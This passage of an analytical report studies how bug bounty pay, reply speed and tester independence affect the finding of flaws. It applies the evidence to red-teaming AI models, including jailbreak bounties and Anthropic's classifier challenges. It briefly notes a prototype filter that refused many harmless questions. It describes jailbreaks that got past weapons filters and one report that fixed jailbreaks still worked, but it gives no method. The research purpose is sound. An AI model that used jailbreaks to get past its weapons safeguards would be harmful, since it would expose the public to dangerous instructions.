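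Someone looking for a jailbreak has to invent each attack, whereas people in the experiments searched a fixed picture for something that might be hidden in it. A tester might give up on a promising idea after a few refusals, much as those people stopped looking early, but none of these studies measured that. The constant refusals resemble the feedback that made people more cautious in Caruso's analysis. However, a refusal shows only that one prompt failed, while people in the experiments learned from the feedback that there had been nothing to find.

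Reviewers paid by the hour can still lose focus. Dewis's volunteers earned a flat £12, and their minds wandered anyway. Higher rewards for rare targets might help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) found that such rewards made people faster and reduced misses, though people still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Earlier experiments on rewards had conflicting results. Overall, this evidence adds modestly to the case for paying a bonus on top of the fee.

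Changing the task may improve detection more than changing the pay. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets, including having them work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection, and it also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), scattering known targets through the task, with feedback, also reduced misses, but the benefit was greatest for targets that matched the known ones. A red team manager could mix known bad transcripts into each day's reading. That result suggests the transcripts should cover every kind of failure that matters, or readers may get better at spotting only some of them.

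### Who chooses the tester and who may publish

A bounty hunter who embarrasses a company can move to another programme, but a contractor depends more on a few clients, who usually decide whom to hire, what to test and how much access to give. Developers use the resulting reports partly to persuade others, so it matters whether the assessor was free to disagree. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) lists confirming safety claims and building confidence in them among the purposes of outside assessments.

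OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with assessors, who sign non-disclosure agreements. One extract requires OpenAI's written approval before assessors publish anything that draws on their work for it. OpenAI describes this as a check for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after such a review. Another extract lets researchers publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from a version of the model that the public can use. This protects criticism of released products, but researchers would need OpenAI's consent to publish a warning about an unreleased model while it could still affect the decision to release.

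The hope of another contract can influence a report even if nothing in the current contract does. Suppose a testing firm earns $100,000 a year in profit from one developer and believes that a harsh report would cut its chance of renewal from 90% to 60%. The harsh report would cost it $30,000 in expected profit the next year. OpenAI's rule that payment never depends on results doesn't cover this, because the loss comes from a contract that nobody has signed yet. But renewal is also one of the few rewards a developer can offer for diligence it can't measure directly.

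Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare the risk of leniency by paid testers to the collapse of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud. They also worry about assessors who own shares in a developer or hope to work for one. Concern for reputation could deter leniency, since a tester known for it would have no credibility. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, note that companies prefer credible auditors for their accounts. But this deterrent works only if outsiders eventually learn what testers missed or left out, and confidentiality makes that less likely.

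Testing organisations have responded in two ways. Apollo Research asks for a fair market price, arguing that a lasting profession needs paying customers. It refuses other grants and investments from the companies it evaluates, and keeps staff off evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. METR, a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents, takes no money from AI companies and is funded mainly by donations. It does use large amounts of free model access from them, which it discloses. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators for at least this kind of disclosure.

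Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers fund testing without choosing the testers. Developers would pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies. An independent non-profit would choose and pay the testers, rotate them after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference. Rotation loses knowledge of the system, as it does in a bounty programme, but here it also limits how much any tester stands to lose by offending one client.

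The fund would remove most of the financial pressure, but its assessors would still need the developer to give them access. METR is already in this position. A company that disliked one of its reports couldn't cut METR's funding, but could stop providing early models and free access. Brundage and colleagues discuss auditors with government backing, including a "regulatory market" in which a government sets the safety results it wants and private organisations compete to oversee companies. A government could legally require developers to give assessors access, which no donor or voluntary fund can do.

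## Whether a larger bounty brings more and better findings

The best evidence on whether researchers respond to larger bounties comes from Google, which more than tripled its top reward for flaws in its web and cloud software in July 2024. Wang and colleagues, all affiliated with Google, found that researchers then reported about a third more bugs. Reports of the most valuable kinds of bug rose far more, but there were so few to begin with that the size of the effect is very uncertain.

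### Google's reward increase

In July 2024 Google raised the maximum reward in its main programme from $31,337 to $101,010, having barely changed the programme's rewards since 2013. It left the rewards for its least important products unchanged. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, using data on 957 bugs from 487 researchers. They counted only distinct security flaws that Google's staff had confirmed, so the increase they found could not have come from worthless reports. None of the results concern AI models.

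Wang and colleagues used three measures of a bug's value. Tier describes how important the product is, and the top tier covers products with global impact. Severity describes how damaging the attack is. Merit is a mark that reviewers give to reports of exceptional quality.

| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
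| Top tier | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| High merit | 1.5 | 5.7 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| High or critical severity | about 10 | about 16 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |

The elasticity is the percentage growth in bugs divided by the percentage growth in what Google actually paid per bug. Average pay rose by 177%, from $1,507 to $4,175, while the number of bugs rose by 37%. This gives an elasticity of 0.21, so doubling the pay would bring roughly 20% more bugs.

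The results are least encouraging for severe bugs. The elasticity for severe bugs is barely higher than for all bugs, and their share of the total did not rise by a statistically significant amount. Researchers seem to have moved to more important products and written better reports, but it is less clear that they found more dangerous attacks.

Average pay is also an imperfect measure of price. It rose partly because Google paid more for the same kind of bug, and partly because the higher rewards led researchers to submit more of the high-paying kinds. Within the top-tier and high-merit groups, average pay rose by only about 125%. If that were the true increase in price, the overall elasticity would be 0.29. Average pay also rose by 76% in two other Google programmes whose reward tables had not changed, so it can rise a lot for other reasons.

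### How well the before-and-after comparison holds up

A simple comparison of averages could mistake steady growth for an effect of the rewards. Wang and colleagues therefore fitted one straight line to the months before the change and another to the months after it:

bugs in a month = a + b × T + j × D + s × D × T

T is the number of months since July 2024, negative for earlier months. D is 0 before July 2024 and 1 afterwards. The jump in the monthly number of bugs when the rewards changed is j, and the change in how fast that number grows is s.

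For all bugs, the estimated jump was 13 a month, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.5 to a rise of 28.6. The change in growth was also too uncertain to rule out zero. The monthly number of high-merit bugs hardly jumped in July, but it then grew faster, by an extra 1.2 bugs each month. Such bugs can take months to find, so a gradual rise is what one would expect if the rewards worked. The number of top-tier bugs jumped and also grew faster, while severe bugs showed no clear change in either the jump or the growth.

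The two programmes with unchanged rewards, which cover abuse risks and open-source software, together received 11% more bugs a month, rising from 14.9 to 16.5. If the main programme would have grown at the same rate without the higher rewards, those rewards account for about 26 percentage points of its 37% growth. Two programmes are a small comparison group, though, and Wang and colleagues treat the comparison as more a visual check than a formal test.

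A bigger problem is that Google launched a separate programme for its cloud products in October 2024, with rewards similar to the new ones, and the publicity alone could have attracted researchers. Cloud products had accounted for about 40% of the bugs, and the overall increase disappeared when Wang and colleagues excluded cloud bugs. They suggest it may also have disappeared because Google gave a large grant in December to a small group of its top researchers. The grant drew them away from the main programme, and the study excludes bugs found through grants and events.

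The increases in top-tier and high-merit bugs remained when the cloud products were excluded. The evidence that higher rewards bring more of the most valued bugs is therefore stronger than the evidence that they bring more bugs overall.

Even the stronger result depends on very few bugs. The monthly averages imply about six top-tier bugs in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after it. If researchers had found 12 in the earlier period, the elasticity would have been about 3 instead of 7. High-merit bugs were slightly more common, with about 27 before the change and 34 after it.

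Google also redrew its reward table when it raised rewards. The highest-paying column had covered applications that let an attacker take over a Google account, and it now covers a list of top-tier sites and anything with global impact. Some of the growth in top-tier bugs could therefore come from reviewers sorting similar bugs differently. The merit mark doesn't depend on these columns, so it is a useful second measure, although the staff who award it knew that rewards had gone up.

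Other causes are harder to check. Wang and colleagues know of no major change during the study in the rewards offered by Google's main competitors or in the software that Google's programme covered. But they couldn't check every rival programme, or the brokers who buy flaws for resale and sometimes offer far more than any bounty.

### Who found the extra bugs

Newcomers produced much of the overall gain, and they found a larger share of the bugs than newcomers had in either of the two comparison periods. Researchers who had taken part before July 2024 found fewer bugs afterwards than before, but some always stop taking part, and the decline was no steeper than in earlier six-month periods.

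The rewards didn't noticeably increase the number of people submitting a first report each month. Most new researchers never find a bug. The difference came from a small group who were unusually productive in their first six months.

Veteran researchers found more top-tier and high-merit bugs, which suggests that the new rewards redirected their effort. Bugs in normal Google applications, the middle tier, fell from about 29% of the total to 14%, even though the maximum reward for that tier had more than doubled. This fits the prediction by Gal-Or and colleagues that researchers follow relative rewards. The share would also have fallen if reviewers had started putting some of those bugs in a higher tier.

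If researchers did switch, a developer that counted only the extra top-tier bugs would overstate the benefit, because it would leave out what it lost from the switch.

### What each extra bug cost

Google's monthly spending on bounties in these data rose from about $53,000 to $202,000. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase in bugs, Google paid an extra $148,000 a month for 13 more bugs, or roughly $11,500 each. This is nearly three times the new average reward, because Google also paid more for the bugs it would have received anyway.

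That waste almost disappears for top-tier bugs. By the same calculation, each extra one cost about $17,600, compared with an average reward of $16,600. Google had been receiving only one every three months, so it had few existing reports to overpay for. Each extra high-merit bug cost $13,900, compared with an average reward of $11,600.

How much a developer should pay also depends heavily on which elasticity it uses. Under the sizing rule described earlier, an elasticity of 0.21 justifies a bounty of only 17% of the harm a finding avoids. The estimate for high-merit bugs would justify 68%, but its confidence interval implies a range of 41% to 90%. A developer could reasonably conclude that it should pay much more for its most valuable findings, but the estimate is too imprecise to show how much more.

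### A weaker response across HackerOne

Sridhar and Ng also found a low overall elasticity, of between 0.1 and 0.2, in their HackerOne data. Their programmes belonged to companies of many sizes and paid a median bounty of about $367, well below Google's average. In the version that compares each programme with itself over time, the relationship between bounties and reports is:

change in monthly reports = 0.68 × change in the natural logarithm of the bounty

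Doubling the bounty adds about 0.47 valid reports a month (0.68 × 0.69), an increase of about 12% for the median programme, which received four a month.

Sridhar and Ng think their estimate is probably too low, because they had no measure of severity. Severe flaws earn more and often take longer to find, so the average bounty may be high in a month when researchers found a few difficult flaws. Companies may also raise their bounties because they are receiving few reports, which would make higher bounties look less effective than they are. Sridhar and Ng used statistical methods to address this reverse causation for new programmes and repair times, but not for bounties.

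The result also depends on how they measured the bounty. When they again compared each programme with itself, but used the median bounty in dollars instead of the logarithm of the average, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Google's single large increase is a clearer test than these gradual changes, but it covers only one company.

A company's size and fame made little difference to how many reports it received. A company at the 75th percentile for revenue received only 0.05 more reports a month than one at the 25th, and the equivalent gap for Twitter followers was 0.09. Sridhar and Ng take this as good news for small companies that can't afford large bounties. It is also a reason not to assume that researchers will work for an AI developer just because it is famous.

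### What a larger crowd adds

People may also search more when they have fewer other ways to earn money. The start of the pandemic tested this, because many security researchers lost their jobs or were put on leave. Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues studied the pandemic's effect on Bugcrowd in *The Simple Economics of an External Shock*. They compared March to May 2020 with the same months of other years between 2017 and 2021, according to a column published by CEPR, an economic research network.

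According to *The Simple Economics of an External Shock*, the pandemic led to a huge increase in submissions and brought in more new researchers. Researchers were willing to supply more findings at any given price. In the formula for expected pay, losing a job has much the same effect as a higher bounty, because a week of unpaid searching no longer means giving up a week's wages. But the pandemic was not a clean experiment, because companies' needs also changed during those months.

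When more researchers take part, submissions rise more than new findings do, because many of them find the same flaws. Suppose ten people look for one flaw and each has a 10% chance of finding it. On average they submit one valid report, and there is a 65% chance that at least one of them finds the flaw. With 20 people, the average doubles to two valid reports, but the chance that the flaw is found rises only to 88%. The average number of duplicates more than triples, from 0.35 to 1.12, and the chance that a valid report earns the bounty falls from 65% to 44%.

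A developer that judged a reward increase by the number of valid reports would therefore overestimate the benefit. Google's study avoids this mistake by merging duplicates. The newcomers who join when jobs are scarce may also differ from those Google attracted with a $101,010 reward. A specialist with a well-paid job is less likely to need the work, but might take part for a six-figure reward.

### Why the crowd and the specialists differ

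HackerOne managers told Sridhar and Ng that inexperienced researchers care least about bounty size, because they want exposure. The best researchers have more opportunities and respond more to money. This would explain how the total number of reports can respond weakly to bounty size while the number of the most valuable reports responds strongly.

The overall elasticity is the average of each group's elasticity, weighted by how many reports the group contributes. Suppose 90 of a programme's 100 annual reports come from ordinary researchers with an elasticity of 0.1, and 10 come from specialists with an elasticity of 1.5. The overall elasticity is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.24. If the bounty doubles and these elasticities hold, ordinary researchers send 99 reports and specialists send 25. Total reports rise by only 24%, although specialists' output more than doubles.

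Google's figures follow a similar pattern. High-merit bugs made up about 4% of the total before July 2024 but about a third of the increase afterwards. A small number of researchers also do much of the work on HackerOne. Sridhar and Ng cite a figure that the top 7% submitted nearly 40% of the valid reports.

No one has tested this account directly. Neither study estimated a separate elasticity for each researcher, and Google's high-merit bugs don't all come from specialists. Still, the account fits both sets of results better than the idea that researchers in general care a great deal about bounty size, or that they hardly care at all.

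It would also favour payments aimed at particular people. Sridhar and Ng describe how Google paid established researchers a high retainer plus performance bonuses, similar to the fee plus bonus discussed earlier. Jack Cable, a leading researcher on HackerOne, liked this arrangement. If other large companies copied it, smaller ones might lose the best researchers. Mårten Mickos, HackerOne's chief executive at the time, was less worried, because researchers need two or three years to build a strong reputation and companies with less money can hire them during that time.

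Finding universal jailbreaks probably depends more on specialists than finding ordinary software bugs does, which would make a large prize more effective. But this is an extrapolation from web security, and some skilled jailbreakers may be academics or hobbyists who care more about publishing than about $50,000.

### What hunters want besides money

The main alternative to raising bounties is to improve a program's other terms. In the survey by Akgul and colleagues, money and learning both ranked at the top, and hunters' worst complaints were about communication. The survey is more careful than most industry polls. The researchers first asked 56 hunters to list everything that affected their choices, which produced 54 factors. Another 159 hunters then rated each factor's importance, and 24 people gave interviews.

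Ratings on a seven-point scale are hard to average, because the step from "very" to "extremely" important may not equal the step below it. Akgul and colleagues used only the order in which each person placed the factors. Their model gives each factor a worth, π, so that:

chance that a hunter ranks factor j above factor k = π for j / (π for j + π for k)

As an invented example, if fair grading had a worth of 0.04 and a simple reporting form 0.02, a hunter would put fair grading first two-thirds of the time. A developer can use this method to rank the factors, but not to work out how many dollars a quick reply is worth. The survey also asked about challenges separately from benefits, so it doesn't directly compare a slow reply with a small bounty.

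The sample may understate the harm from poor communication. Most responses probably came from messages the researchers sent to 586 people with a public bug report in the first half of 2020, and anyone who had already given up in frustration was unlikely to receive a message. On the other hand, the complaints may overstate the harm, because people often complain loudly about things that don't change what they do.

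Sridhar and Ng's data allow a rough check of whether researchers submit more reports to programmes that fix flaws faster. The median programme took 52 days to resolve a flaw, and in the analysis that compares each programme with itself, each extra day was associated with 0.035 fewer reports a month. If that is right, fixing flaws two weeks sooner would bring in about as many extra reports as doubling the bounty. But the estimate is not statistically significant, and it changes sign in another version of the analysis. Repair time also differs from reply time, since a company can answer a researcher on the first day even if the repair takes two months.

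Researchers may also put in more effort when a company publishes the flaws they find. Sridhar and Ng cite a HackerOne finding that researchers become much more active in a programme once publication starts. They attribute this to a desire for publicity, but hunters in Akgul's survey ranked reputation near the bottom. Hunters can also learn from published reports what a programme's flaws look like, which could explain some of the effect. The size of the effect is uncertain because HackerOne sells these programmes and companies that choose to publish may differ in other ways.

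### Whether reputation sways reviewers

A researcher also has to consider the chance that the company will accept a valid report. Raising that chance from 60% to 90% increases expected pay as much as a 50% larger bounty would. *From Reviewers' Lens* examined reviewers' decisions on 9,942 published HackerOne reports, of which they rejected 1,400.

The study sorted the reasons for rejecting reports of one common type of problem, in which a system reveals information it should keep private. Some reports described problems the reviewer couldn't reproduce, or test passwords that opened nothing. Others described real behaviour that the company had decided to accept, because the risk was low, the information was already public or the feature worked as intended. An outside researcher can't always predict these decisions, because they depend on what the company considers harmful.

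The paper also examines whether reviewers favour well-known researchers, using 259 pairs of reports with very similar text but different outcomes. The researcher with the higher reputation score got the better outcome in 60% of the pairs, and the researcher with the lower score did in 25%. The scores were equal in the rest.

This doesn't establish favouritism. HackerOne's scores depend on reviewers' decisions, and the study took the scores from researchers' profiles, so they may already reflect the decision being studied. The reports in a pair can also concern different companies, and the same weakness may matter on one website but be harmless on another. In one pair, Palo Alto Software fixed a flaw reported by someone with 8,342 points, while Kubernetes, an open-source project, rejected a similar report by someone with 44.

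A second test used a language model trained on past decisions. Among the reports that the model classified as invalid, human reviewers had accepted 59% from high-reputation researchers but only 31% from the others. This gap could arise without leniency, because better researchers submit more valid reports, so a larger share of the model's rejections of their reports will be wrong. The study's error rates imply that reviewers accepted about 93% of all reports from the high-reputation group and 79% from the other. If the model had the same error rates in both groups, that difference alone would have produced a figure of about 60% for the high-reputation group, close to the observed 59%.

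Some of the difference between 93% and 79% could still come from reviewers' favouritism, which these tests can't separate from researchers' skill. The sample is also unusual, since 86% of the published reports were valid, far above the share that earns a payment on Bugcrowd. A better test would hide researchers' names from half of the reviewers and compare the two groups' decisions.

### Silence and secrecy at AI developers

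AI researchers first have to find out where to send a report. Many of those who spoke to Longpre and colleagues did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of problem, and several of OpenAI's channels may cover the same flaw. This confusion helps explain why many people post jailbreaks on social media instead. A larger bounty would do little to attract people who don't know the programme exists, although news coverage of the increase might reach them.

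Researchers also wanted to know whether they could stay anonymous, whether they could publish and whom the developer would tell. Longpre and colleagues reviewed 12 reporting systems and found that only three, including Anthropic's HackerOne form, allow anonymous reports, while nine provide for public disclosure. They warn that unclear rules may make researchers hesitate to report.

iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, describes a researcher's complaint about how Anthropic handled jailbreak reports. The researcher worked with staff at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT, which coordinates reports of security flaws. They found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. Anthropic marked the reports as "resolved", but when the researcher retried one of the jailbreaks shortly before the company's stock market listing in November, the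 same prompts still worked. The researcher also said that Anthropic had not answered further messages.

This is one person's account, and a single retest can't show how often the jailbreak succeeds. Anthropic might have reduced its success rate without blocking it completely, or it might have returned in a later model. But software researchers normally take "resolved" to mean that the flaw is gone. For jailbreaks, developers could report the success rate before and after a fix, which would be more accurate and give researchers a reason to keep testing.

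Developers have reasonable explanations for some of these problems. Secrecy protects the public when the subject is biological weapons. Reporting forms have to be a compromise because researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted short ones, while recipients wanted more detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop the shared reporting system that came out of this work.

A company can keep a jailbreak secret and still tell its finder within a few days whether the report is valid, what happens next and when to expect a decision. If even a few specialists leave because they get no reply, replying promptly could be a cheaper way to keep them than a large increase in the bounty.

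### An experiment on price and replies

Google has published the effect of a reward increase, but only for ordinary software. It is unclear whether any AI developer has done so for jailbreaks. Past increases would be hard to interpret anyway, because OpenAI and Anthropic changed other terms of their biology bounties at the same time.

A better test would keep the model, questions and grading the same, and randomly assign accepted researchers to different terms. Half could compete for $25,000 and half for $50,000. Half of each group could also be guaranteed a reply within three working days. Comparing the four groups would show how much a larger prize and a faster reply each add, and whether they work better together.

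If a developer raised the reward for only some products or subjects, researchers could switch to those targets, as they may have done at Google, and the comparison would count the switch as new effort. Randomly assigning payment terms to individual researchers avoids this problem. But participants in the same programme may talk to each other, and someone offered half as much as a colleague might resent it. The developer could announce the random assignment in advance and pay the lower-paid winners the difference after the experiment, although it would have to keep the planned top-up secret until then.

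Jailbreaks would be too rare for the number found to be a good measure of success. Google's earlier rate was 1.5 high-merit bugs a month. If two equal groups each started at that rate and bugs arrived independently, an experiment would need about 15 months to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in one group. If each group started at only one universal jailbreak every four months, the same test would take more than seven years.

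Effort is easier to measure, from participants' prompt logs and their own records of time spent thinking or working elsewhere. Suppose researchers spend 20 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 30. Comparing two groups of 100 would probably detect an increase of about 12 hours per researcher. The developer could also plant a gap in the filters and count how many people in each group find it. If researchers offered the larger prize spent more hours but found the gap no more often, the developer would know that it had bought more searching without better results.

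## Whether programmes keep finding flaws as a system matures

Two of the longest public records come from web browsers. Outside researchers reported more than twice as many security flaws in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, in 2021 as in 2012, while their reports on Firefox fell by more than half.

The table gives the number of reports, including duplicates, in selected years. The figures come from *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023), which covers 25,358 valid reports on Chromium from 2008 to 2022 and 6,066 on Firefox from 2012 to 2022. Both browsers have bounty programmes.

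| Year | Chromium, outside | Chromium, internal | Firefox, outside | Firefox, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 741 | 867 | 196 | 502 |
| 2015 | 801 | 762 | 236 | 460 |
| 2017 | 1,024 | 1,590 | 282 | 555 |
| 2019 | 1,241 | 1,908 | 131 | 311 |
| 2021 | 1,665 | 1,130 | 88 | 206 |

Duplicate reports to Chromium fell from 26 for every 100 original reports in 2012 to 15 in 2021, probably because its programmers kept adding new code for researchers to search. Duplicates should have become more common if researchers had been competing for a shrinking stock of flaws. High-severity and critical reports, from outsiders and staff together, rose by only about a quarter, while all reports rose by about three-quarters. The real increase in these serious reports may have been larger, because many reports have no severity rating and the share without one grew.

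Reports of flaws in Firefox fell both from outsiders and from inside Mozilla, which makes the browser. Outsiders leaving for programmes that paid better would not explain the fall in internal reports. In 2021 it would have been reasonable to think that Firefox was running out of flaws, but reports would also have fallen if everyone had searched less.

### Flaws that two people find

Atefi and colleagues also measured how often a second person independently reported the same flaw. All else equal, a flaw that people keep rediscovering is probably easy to find. They compared stable releases, which the public uses, with development releases, which are mostly for testers.

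| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a second finder | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
| Outside researchers who reported flaws | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days to repair | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

Atefi and colleagues conclude that testers find many of the easy flaws before the public gets the software. In Chromium, people rediscovered flaws in stable releases twice as often as flaws in pre-release versions. But the stable releases had 6.5 times as many outside researchers, and each flaw stayed open 6.5 times as long, so one would expect far more than twice the rediscoveries if the flaws were equally easy to find. In Firefox, people rediscovered fewer flaws in stable releases even though more researchers worked on them, but those researchers had somewhat less time.

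A second report of the same flaw was most likely in the first few days after the first, then the chance dropped quickly and stayed low for a long time. This suggests that a small number of flaws are easy to find and a larger number can stay hidden for years. Some of the easy ones still reach stable releases, so Atefi and colleagues suggest giving researchers more incentive to work on development versions.

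Outsiders and staff tended to find different kinds of flaws. Chromium's staff most often reported code that reads or writes beyond the memory set aside for it, while outsiders most often reported code that uses memory after the program has released it. Outsiders also sent more of the critical reports in both browsers. A developer that closed its bounty and relied on its own staff would therefore lose some reviewing effort and also be more likely to miss the kinds of flaws that outsiders tend to find.

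Outsiders' reports match the flaws that attackers exploit less closely. The researchers identified 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited. All 37 Chromium flaws affected stable releases, compared with 79% of outsiders' reports. In Firefox, 62.5% of the exploited flaws were critical, compared with about 26% of outsiders' reports, and attackers most often used flaws in a component that outsiders seldom reported on. These percentages are rough because they rest on only 55 exploited flaws. The Chromium difference is unsurprising, since an attacker gains little from breaking a version that only testers use.

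### The dispute over ageing code

Security researchers were arguing about whether fixing flaws makes software safer well before most companies had bounties. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla argued that the data showed no clear improvement in software from finding and fixing flaws. If a product has thousands of flaws and people find them more or less at random, an attacker is unlikely to find the one a researcher has just reported, so fixing it prevents little harm. Meanwhile, the published fix shows attackers how to break into any computer whose owner hasn't installed it.

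Ozment and Schechter were somewhat more hopeful in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied seven and a half years of reports on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and separated flaws in the oldest code from those in later additions. Reports of flaws in the oldest code declined, but slowly. The median flaw there survived for at least 2.6 years.

The dispute depends partly on how often two people find the same flaw. In an earlier study cited by Atefi and colleagues, Ozment counted 14 rediscoveries in Microsoft's security bulletins, or 7.7% of the flaws listed. The browser data, which cover thousands of reports, give a similar range. Rescorla's argument requires rediscovery to be negligible, and these rates are too high for that, although most flaws had only one known finder. The rates would be higher if the flaws had been left unrepaired, because nobody can rediscover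 a flaw after it is repaired.

### What AI found in old software in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies and maintainers of important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. The companies in this scheme, Project Glasswing, found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. People have so far rated more than 33,000 of the flaws high or critical. The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher.

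Some of the flaws were very old. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, so it was already there when Ozment and Schechter did their study. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw.

Microsoft's monthly security updates show the same surge. A year ago they averaged around 100 fixes, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted 200 in June, and CyberScoop reported 974 in September. *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (Otto, 2026) reports 1,413 in October and 1,094 in November.

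New code could explain some of this, and none of these counts separates old flaws from new ones. But Microsoft explained in *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (May 2026) that AI was finding more problems, mostly of familiar kinds, in code the company had already studied closely. Microsoft had not lowered its threshold for what needs a fix. It had also found a larger share of that month's flaws itself, so the surge is better evidence that flaws remained than that bounties were bringing in reports.

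Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in Firefox 148, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. The Firefox data of Atefi and colleagues contain 268 original reports for all of 2021. The browser has changed a great deal since then, and the two sources may count flaws differently. Even so, the low numbers of 2021 now look more like the result of ineffective searching than of a lack of flaws.

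In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity is much more sceptical. He examined Anthropic's public record of its open-source work, which by November listed 37,966 findings, only 217 of them marked as fixed. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanning service. These are good reasons not to treat every AI finding as a security gain, but they have little bearing on the 129,000, because most of those came from partners, many of them checking their own products.

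Garrity's figures also show that the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. He had warned that the longer findings wait for a repair, the more likely it is that someone else will find them first. Anthropic updates the record in large batches, so the timing of its updates may explain part of the jump. But if many people search the same code with similar models, they will probably find the same flaws more often than the browser researchers did. That would make each repair more valuable and weaken Rescorla's objection.

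Attackers haven't yet used many of the new flaws. Of about 95,000 flaws catalogued this year across all companies, roughly 0.2% are on the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited, according to Krebs on Security. This could mean most of the repairs were unnecessary or came in time. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and studies software flaws, wrote on his blog that AI is better at working backwards from a published repair than at attacking closed-source software directly, Otto reports. If so, the danger Rescorla saw in publishing repairs has grown, even if his doubts about finding flaws have not held up.

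### Why reports fell while flaws remained

The surge is consistent with the evidence that bounty reports decline after launch, but it means the decline can't be taken as a sign that few flaws remain. Researchers stop looking when the next flaw would take too long to find for the bounty on offer, however many flaws may be left.

Suppose a product has 1,000 flaws of equal value to the developer. Each of the easiest 100 takes 5 days to find, each of the next 300 takes 40, and each of the last 600 takes 400. Researchers value their time at $500 a day, and the bounty is $5,000 per flaw.

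| Group | Cost of finding each by hand | Cost if a tool saves 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy flaws | $2,500 | $250 |
| 300 harder flaws | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| 600 hardest flaws | $200,000 | $20,000 |

At first, researchers report the 100 easy flaws and then stop. The programme looks finished, although 90% of the flaws remain. The developer could get reports of the next 300 by raising the bounty to $20,000, at a cost of $6 million. With the new tool, researchers would report the same 300 at the old bounty of $5,000, for $1.5 million (ignoring the price of the tool). Reports would then stop again, with 600 flaws remaining.

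The example greatly oversimplifies the stages, but it shows why a lack of new reports is evidence of what a particular group of researchers can find with their particular tools. It also fits HackerOne's finding about the value of better search tools. People who expect a fixed group to run out of ideas were right about human researchers, but they would have been wrong to infer that the software had few flaws left.

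AI searchers may also run out of easy flaws. Microsoft fixed fewer flaws in November than in October, and Firefox 160 fixed almost 100, compared with 271 in Firefox 150. One lower month and two releases are too little evidence to establish a decline, particularly since a better model could make more flaws easy to find.

### Five campaigns against Anthropic's classifiers

The records for AI models are much shorter. The best series concerns Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against questions about weapons. Anthropic described the first two rounds in February 2025 and the fourth in its 2026 announcement of a redesigned system.

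| Date | Target | Effort | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, over two months | Prototype filters, ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 183 people, more than 3,000 hours | Up to $15,000 | No universal jailbreak |
| 3–10 February 2025 | Revised filters, eight questions on chemical weapons | 339 people, about 3,700 hours, more than 300,000 chats | Prizes of $10,000 and $20,000, with $55,000 paid in the end | Four entrants or teams passed every question, one with a universal jailbreak |
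| May 2025, about a week | New version of the filters, all four kinds of weapon | Not given | Up to $25,000 | Not given |
| Announced in 2026 | Redesigned filters (Constitutional Classifiers++) | More than 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | Not given as a single maximum | One high-risk flaw, no universal jailbreak |
| 2026, still open | Live filters on Anthropic's most advanced model, questions on biology | Not given | Up to $35,000 | Not given |

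Researchers failed to break the filters, then succeeded, then failed again, but the numbers are too small to show that the filters weakened and then recovered, even if nothing else had changed. If researchers found universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of one every 3,700 hours, they would still find none in 3,000 hours about 44% of the time, and none in 1,700 hours about 63% of the time.

Much else changed between the two rounds. The prototype that withstood the 2024 round refused so many harmless questions, and used so much computing power, that Anthropic considered it impractical to deploy. The version that entrants broke in February 2025 was much less strict with ordinary users. The second round also had fewer questions, all on a single subject, and an automatic grader told entrants immediately whether an answer had enough detail. A real attacker would have to try out the instructions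 to learn that. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged for the whole week, whereas in normal use it could watch for repeated attempts and respond.

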